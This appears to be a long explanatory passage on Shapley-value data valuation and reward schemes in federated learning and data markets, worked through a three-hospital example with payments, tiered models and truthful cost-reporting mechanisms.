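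Very different games can have the same Shapley values. Suppose a test set draws equally on three sources of data, and a model gets a test example right exactly when it was trained on data from the same source. In one federation, three clients each hold a different source. In another, clients 1 and 2 both hold the same two sources and client 3 holds the third. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both federations. But in the first, every pair of clients scores 2/3, while in the second, clients 1 and 2 together score 2/3 and client 3 with either of them scores 1. Nobody could tell from the values alone that client 3 is indispensable in the second federation.

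The theorem covers every possible utility function, but those of real models are more regular. Wang and colleagues prove that choosing by Shapley value is optimal if the data divide into good and bad records, replacing a bad record with a good one never lowers any set's score, and the developer wants to keep as many records as there are good ones. This fits Data Shapley's earlier success in finding wrong labels. They also show that the method works when a set's score is an increasing function of a sum of separate scores for its records. To predict whether selection will work on a given dataset, they fit such a function to the real scores. In their experiments, a good fit was associated with good selection.

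*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* replies that the values are usable, but that adding them up is the mistake. A sum treats records as independent, so it can pile up data that help with the same test cases and neglect the rest. The proposed method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each record on each test case. These cost almost nothing extra, because accuracy is an average over test cases. It then chooses records one at a time to maximise

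$$\sum_{v} \bigl(1 - e^{-\lambda\, \hat u_v(M)}\bigr) ,$$

where $\hat u_v(M)$ is the total value of the chosen set $M$ for test case $v$. The curve flattens as a test case accumulates value, so further records that help with the same case count for less.

Suppose two records are each worth 0.5 for the first patient and nothing for the second, and a third record is worth 0.4 for the second patient only. Adding the values favours the first two records, which total 1.0, over a mixed pair of one of them and the third, which totals 0.9. With $\lambda = 2$, NASH scores the first two at 0.86 and the mixed pair at 1.18, so it selects the pair that helps both patients.

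In experiments from small tabular datasets to fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion parameters, NASH beat both random choice and plain Data Shapley at every selection size. Plain Data Shapley was sometimes worse than random, but improved when the researchers added wrong labels, as Wang and colleagues' theory predicts. NASH still did better. The supporting theory assumes that each record either only helps or only harms a given test case, which the researchers found to be nearly true.

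NASH selects a good set of data, but it doesn't price each record. How much a record helps depends on which ones the developer has already chosen, so a useful record may be left out because a similar one is already in the set. Its owner may still deserve credit if the record was part of the data that trained the existing model. The Shapley value is suited to assigning that credit, but its averaging hides which combinations work best. If the hospitals have to continue with only two members, they should compare the scores of the three possible pairs and ignore the Shapley values.

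## Turning data values into rewards

In the accuracy game, hospitals A and B each earned 11.33 points of credit and C earned 5.33. The hospitals can turn these values into rewards by converting them into money or by giving larger contributors a better model than smaller ones.

### Dividing a sum of money

Suppose a health agency gives the hospitals $280,000 for building the model. Their Shapley values add up to 28 points, so each point earns $10,000. A and B get $113,333 each, and C gets $53,333. Because the Shapley value is efficient, the payments use up the whole budget. Paying by leave-one-out values at the same rate would leave $180,000 unspent.

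Some contributors' data has a negative value. In *Hierarchically Fair Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) valued ten participants' data with four learning algorithms, and one participant's data had a negative value under two of them. They doubt that self-interested participants would join if they might have to pay to contribute. They add that data with a negative value may contain rare cases that the model should learn to recognise.

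Suppose a hospital D joins, and the values for A, B, C and D are 12, 12, 6 and −2. Taken literally, these values mean that D owes $20,000. If the hospitals raise D's value to zero, the others are due $300,000, but only $280,000 is available. The hospitals then have to scale the payments down to $112,000, $112,000 and $56,000, which breaks additivity. A better response is to find out why D's value is negative. If D's labels are wrong, the hospitals can leave its records out and retrain. If D treats unusual patients, the test set may contain too few similar patients.

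A hospital's costs can also exceed its payment. If preparing the records cost A and B $45,000 each and C $60,000, C would lose $6,667 by taking part. The hospitals could first reimburse the $150,000 in costs and then divide the remaining $130,000 by Shapley value. Including reimbursement, A and B would get $97,619 each and C would get $84,762. But reimbursement gives every hospital a reason to overstate its costs.

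### Better models for larger contributors

In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reward each party with a model, without any payments. They argue that a hospital mainly wants a better model, that there may be no clear source of revenue, and that parties with valuable data may be unable to pay to join.

A model can be copied for almost nothing, so the rewards can add up to more than the 28 points that the full model gained. Sim and colleagues therefore adapt the conditions of game theory:

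- **Feasibility:** nobody gets a model worth more than one trained on everyone's data.
- **Weak efficiency:** at least one party gets that best model.
- **Individual rationality:** nobody gets a worse model than it could train alone.
- **Fairness:** the null player and symmetry axioms apply to the models' worth, and more useful data earn a better model.
- **Stability:** no set of parties could all get better models by leaving together.
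- **Group welfare:** the rewards add up to as much as possible.

No scheme can fully meet all of these, so theirs has an adjustable parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Party $i$ receives a model worth

$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi^*}\right)^{\rho} v(N) ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is its Shapley value, $\phi^*$ is the largest Shapley value and $v(N)$ is the worth of the full model. A and B always get the full model, which is right for 78% of test patients. C's model depends on $\rho$:

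| $\rho$ | Points gained by C's model | Accuracy of C's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 19.2 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 24.1 | 74% |
| 0 | 28 | 78% |

At $\rho = 1$, rewards are proportional to Shapley values. At $\rho = 0$, everyone gets the same model and the scheme no longer meets the fairness condition.

Proportional rewards can give a party a reason to leave. In an example from Sim and colleagues, two parties' data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 5 and 3. The first party gets the full model, worth 8, and the second gets one worth 3/5 of that, or 4.8, which is less than the 5 it could achieve alone. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.92 raises the second party's reward to 5. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* instead changes the value itself, crediting proportional rather than absolute improvements.

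Sim and colleagues produce a weaker model by adding random noise to the other parties' labels before training. This requires a trusted party that holds everyone's records, and hospitals A, B and C have no such party. They also measure a model's worth by how much the data reduce uncertainty about its parameters, so the parties don't need to agree on a test set. This measure is only a proxy for accuracy. In their experiments on diabetes and house prices, parties' predictions got worse about 15% of the time even though their rewards had risen by this measure.

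### Weaker models within federated learning

*Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and Wang, 2020) gives clients unequal models during federated training. In each round, the server tests every client's update on validation data and converts the accuracy into a reputation, using a formula that exaggerates differences between clients. It then sends each client a share of the combined update, starting with the largest changes. When clients hold different amounts of data, the share is the client's reputation as a fraction of the highest reputation, multiplied by its number of records as a fraction of the largest number held by any client.

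If the hospitals' own updates scored 70%, 70% and 54% round after round, C's reputation would settle at 64% of A's. C has 22% as many records as A, so the two factors together would give it only 14% of each combined update. The server also removes any client whose reputation falls below a threshold, set at a third of an equal share in these tests. Lyu and colleagues found that this rule caught a free rider who sent random numbers, but warn that a high threshold could exclude too many clients.

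In a test with 20 clients and handwritten digits, the client with the best model reached 93.3% accuracy, which was better than the 90.6% from training alone but worse than the 96.3% from federated averaging, where all the clients share one model.

Xu, Lyu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2021), do without validation data. They score a coalition by how closely its combined update points in the same direction as everyone's, and approximate each client's Shapley value by the alignment of its own update. If $r_i$ is a running average of client $i$'s alignment, the client receives this fraction of the combined update:

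$$\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)} .$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls "altruism". With averages of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for A, B and C, C gets 52% of the update at $\beta = 1$ and 57% at $\beta = 2$. An infinite $\beta$ would give everyone the whole update. In a test with five clients, those with 20%, 40% and 60% wrong labels lost 35%, 68% and 83% of the update on average, and the two with clean labels lost at most 3.5%. But a hospital with unusual patients can also have an update that points in a different direction, and this method would send it less.

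Zhang and colleagues sort clients into tiers by facts that anyone can verify, such as the amount of data or the cost of collecting it, instead of by data values. Each tier has its own model. A higher-tier client contributes only as much data to a lower tier's model as the lower-tier clients hold. If C formed the lower tier, its model would learn from 1,000 records from each hospital, and the model for A and B would learn from all 10,000 records.

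This would not necessarily be bad for C's patients, because about 21% of the 3,000 records (640) would come from minority patients, compared with 8% in the larger set. Tiers are also easy to explain and do not depend on the learning algorithm. However, contributors can inflate their record counts by copying records unless someone checks for duplicates.

### What the usual measure misses

Researchers usually judge these schemes by the correlation between clients' contributions and their rewards. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2020) gives an example in which clients contribute 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 then give a correlation of 0.91, and rewards of 2, 4 and 20 give a correlation of 1. In their experiments, Xu and Lyu measure a client's contribution by the accuracy it reaches training alone and its reward by the accuracy of its final model, as do Lyu and colleagues.

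The correlation ignores how large the differences are and whether anyone is better off. All three unequal schemes below get a perfect score:

| | A | B | C | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 70% | 70% | 54% | |
| Slightly weaker model for C | 78% | 78% | 77% | 1 |
| Much weaker model for C | 78% | 78% | 63% | 1 |
| Everyone gains little or loses | 71% | 71% | 50% | 1 |
| Same model for everyone | 78% | 78% | 78% | Undefined |

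In the fourth row, C does worse than it would alone. In the last row, the rewards do not vary, so the correlation is undefined. To compute a correlation for federated averaging, Lyu and colleagues had clients exchange updates in turn, which gave the clients models with insignificant differences in accuracy. The resulting correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.60 and mostly reflect noise. The low scores for federated averaging are therefore weak evidence that it treats contributors unfairly.

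Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of contribution, because it leaves out what a client's data add to other clients' data. For this reason, Sim and colleagues reject rewarding each party by the worth of its own data.

### When patients bear the penalty

Sim and colleagues' scheme at $\rho = 1$ meets every condition on their list except maximum group welfare. C gets a better model than it could train alone, and no set of hospitals could do better by leaving. Yet C's model would be right for 63% of test patients, when a model that is right for 78% already exists. C's model would therefore make about 150 more mistakes per 1,000 patients, and the people affected did not choose how many records C supplied.

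Taik and colleagues, who object to such penalties, found that almost a third of the papers they reviewed were about rewarding contributions. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) warns against incentives that skew a model towards some hospitals, "effectively punishing the patients" at others for conduct they may not have known about or controlled.

Xu and Lyu defend unequal models by pointing out that participants often compete. Clinical trial data are expensive to collect, and the participants who spent the most on them may not join if everyone gets the same model. A defender could add that C's patients still benefit, since the model C could train alone would be right for only 54% of them.

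This defence depends on whether A and B would refuse to share. They reach 72% without C and 78% with C, so excluding C would leave their own patients with a model that scores 6 points lower. The threat to refuse is most credible if the hospitals compete for patients, and weak if one public network runs all three. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a network that wants patients to receive the same quality of care at every hospital, where equal performance is the natural aim.

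### One model for everyone, with payments

The hospitals can give everyone the best model and reward contributions separately, with money. In *A Framework for Incentivized Collaborative Learning* (2023), clinics pay to take part and all receive the updated model. A clinic has a reason to join if it expects the improvement to be worth more than it pays.

The Shapley value can also set these payments, but the game changes because each member of a coalition gets its own copy of the model. Suppose a point of accuracy is worth $10,000 to each hospital, so the three copies are worth $840,000 in total. If a coalition's worth is its score multiplied by its number of members, the Shapley values are 29.33 points each for A and B and 25.33 for C. Each hospital's copy is worth 28 points, so C pays $26,667, and A and B receive $13,333 each.

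C therefore receives money when an outside agency pays for the model and pays when the hospitals settle among themselves. It still gains more than it would alone, with a net benefit of $253,333 instead of $40,000. But C may not have the cash to pay, and a point may be worth less to a hospital with fewer patients. The ethics paper also quotes a warning that hospitals may "pay double", first with their data and then to use the model.

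Hospitals that insist on unequal models can compromise by setting a minimum for what each one receives. Xu and colleagues show how to set $\beta$ so that every client receives at least a chosen share of each update. If the lowest alignment is 0.2, guaranteeing 90% requires a $\beta$ of about 7.4, far above the values of 1 to 2 in their experiments. In Sim and colleagues' scheme, guaranteeing C at least 76% accuracy requires a $\rho$ of about 0.1. Either setting makes the hospitals' models nearly the same, so a hospital gains little by contributing more.

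*Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (Jiang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) keeps one model and uses each client's contribution to set its influence on that model. A client counts as contributing more if its update points in a different direction from the others', and if a model built without that client makes many errors on the client's data. This is nearly the reverse of Xu and colleagues' rule.

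Suppose hospitals A, B and C have alignments of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 with the other hospitals, and the models built without them have error rates of 24%, 24% and 40%. One version of the method multiplies the two scores, which gives C 83% of the weight. Adding them gives C 60%, and federated averaging gives it 10%. Jiang and colleagues report better and more even performance on two medical imaging tasks. However, a hospital with many wrong labels can also produce unusual updates and high errors, so this rule needs a separate check on data quality.

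### Why sellers misstate their costs

Paying sellers by data value also gives them a reason to misreport what sharing costs them. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies a market where each seller reports a cost and the platform chooses how much data to take from each seller so as to maximise the buyers' benefit minus the reported costs.

Under leave-one-out, the platform pays a seller the buyers' benefit with that seller in the market minus their benefit without it. If the seller overstates its cost, the platform takes less of its data and may take more from others. The extra data help maintain the buyers' benefit, which still counts toward the seller's payment even though other sellers bore the cost of those data. In a simulated market with one buyer and three sellers, a seller with a true cost of 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under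 the Shapley value. The false report under the Shapley value raised the market's total cost by about 8%.

Myerson payment, named after the economist Roger Myerson, removes this incentive. If the platform takes an amount $f(u)$ from a seller that reports a cost of $u$ per unit, a seller that reports $\hat c$ receives

$$\hat c\, f(\hat c) + \int_{\hat c}^{\infty} f(u)\, du .$$

The first term covers the reported cost. The second adds a bonus for every higher cost at which the platform would still have bought something. Suppose the platform takes $10 - u$ thousand records at a cost of $u$ dollars each, and the seller's true cost is $5 per record:

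| Reported cost per record | Records bought | Payment | True cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 7,000 | $45,500 | $35,000 | $10,500 |
| $5 | 5,000 | $37,500 | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| $8 | 2,000 | $18,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

Under this payment rule, a seller earns the most by reporting their true cost. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy prove that no smaller payment both makes honest reporting the best strategy and covers sellers' costs. The payment takes a lot of computation, because the platform must work out what it would have bought if the seller had reported each higher cost.

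The Myerson payment does not divide a fixed budget or measure contribution. A seller with identical data and a cost of $8 would receive $18,000 under the same schedule, less than half as much. If buyers privately know what the data are worth to them, no payment rule can simultaneously guarantee honest reports, voluntary participation, an efficient outcome and a platform that does not lose money.

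Contributors can also misreport their work. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that rewards clients without a labelled test set. Two clients answer the same question, such as the class of an image, and each earns a point if they agree. Each loses a point if their answers to two different questions match. A client that always answers "healthy" gains nothing, because it agrees equally often in both comparisons. Honest answers earn the most as long as fewer than half the clients are dishonest. But the scheme rewards reliable answers, so a hospital with rare and valuable records could earn little.

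### Whether a hospital would do better alone

A reward scheme fails if contributors prefer to leave. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) retrained medical federations without one hospital at a time and tested each new model on the excluded hospital's patients. Exclusion lowered accuracy by up to 34.4 points on heart disease data and up to 42 points on skin images. A hospital that left might lose less than this by training its own model.

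The way the server combines updates can also remove the benefit of joining. In the skin data, one centre had more than half of the total weight, so it alone determined the result when the server took a weighted median of the updates instead of an average. The other five centres lost between 0 and 0.7 points by leaving, so they gained almost nothing from the federation. Dividing credit differently cannot fix this, so small hospitals should ask about the combining rule before they discuss payment.

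### Dividing revenue in a data market

In a market with many buyers, the platform's choice of which data to sell can matter as much as the formula for dividing revenue. Suppose two sellers have interchangeable datasets and ten buyers will each pay $10,000 for one of them. The platform collects $100,000 whether it sells the first seller's dataset to all ten buyers or sells each dataset to five. The first seller gets all the revenue in the first case and half in the second, and a rule that divides the revenue from each sale according to contribution allows both outcomes.

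Joseph, Song and Chaudhury (2026), in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, respond by having the platform maximise revenue while paying each seller at least a set minimum. They prove that this problem is computationally intractable in general, even with one type of buyer and the same minimum for every seller. When extra data bring diminishing returns, a fast algorithm can guarantee a fraction of the best revenue and the same fraction of each minimum, so a seller could receive less than the promised amount. That fraction shrinks as the number of sellers grows. The proposal also leaves open who sets the minimums and how to stop sellers from exaggerating what they need.

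If sellers set their own prices, the prices may never settle. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a seller's ability to sell the same data to everyone. Suppose three small buyers have $1 each and value dataset 1 three times as highly as dataset 2, while a large buyer has $3 and wants only dataset 1. All of them can buy part of a dataset. At prices of $3 and $1, the small buyers are indifferent, and if they choose dataset 1, its seller earns $6. The second seller then cuts its price to $0.99 and gets most of the small buyers' money, so the first seller cuts its price too. Once the second seller's price falls below $0.50, the first seller earns more by going back to $3, and the cycle starts again.

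Their proof covers specially constructed markets. In their simulations of a market for news data, prices always settled.

### How suppliers are paid in practice

Commercial data sellers mostly charge by quantity. For example, Chaudhury and colleagues note that providers on Snowflake's marketplace can charge per query or per row, and that Bright Data charges per thousand records.

The largest payout connected with AI training data was also based on a count. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees, whether the book was a bestseller or an obscure manual. The settlement compensated for unauthorised copying, so the amount is not a market price for training data, and nobody had to estimate what any book added to a model.

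Paying by record count is popular, probably because both sides can check a count, while a data value depends on a test set, a learning algorithm and a scoring rule that they would have to agree on. If the hospitals divided their $280,000 in proportion to their record counts, A and B would get $126,000 each and C would get $28,000, about half of what it would get under the Shapley value.
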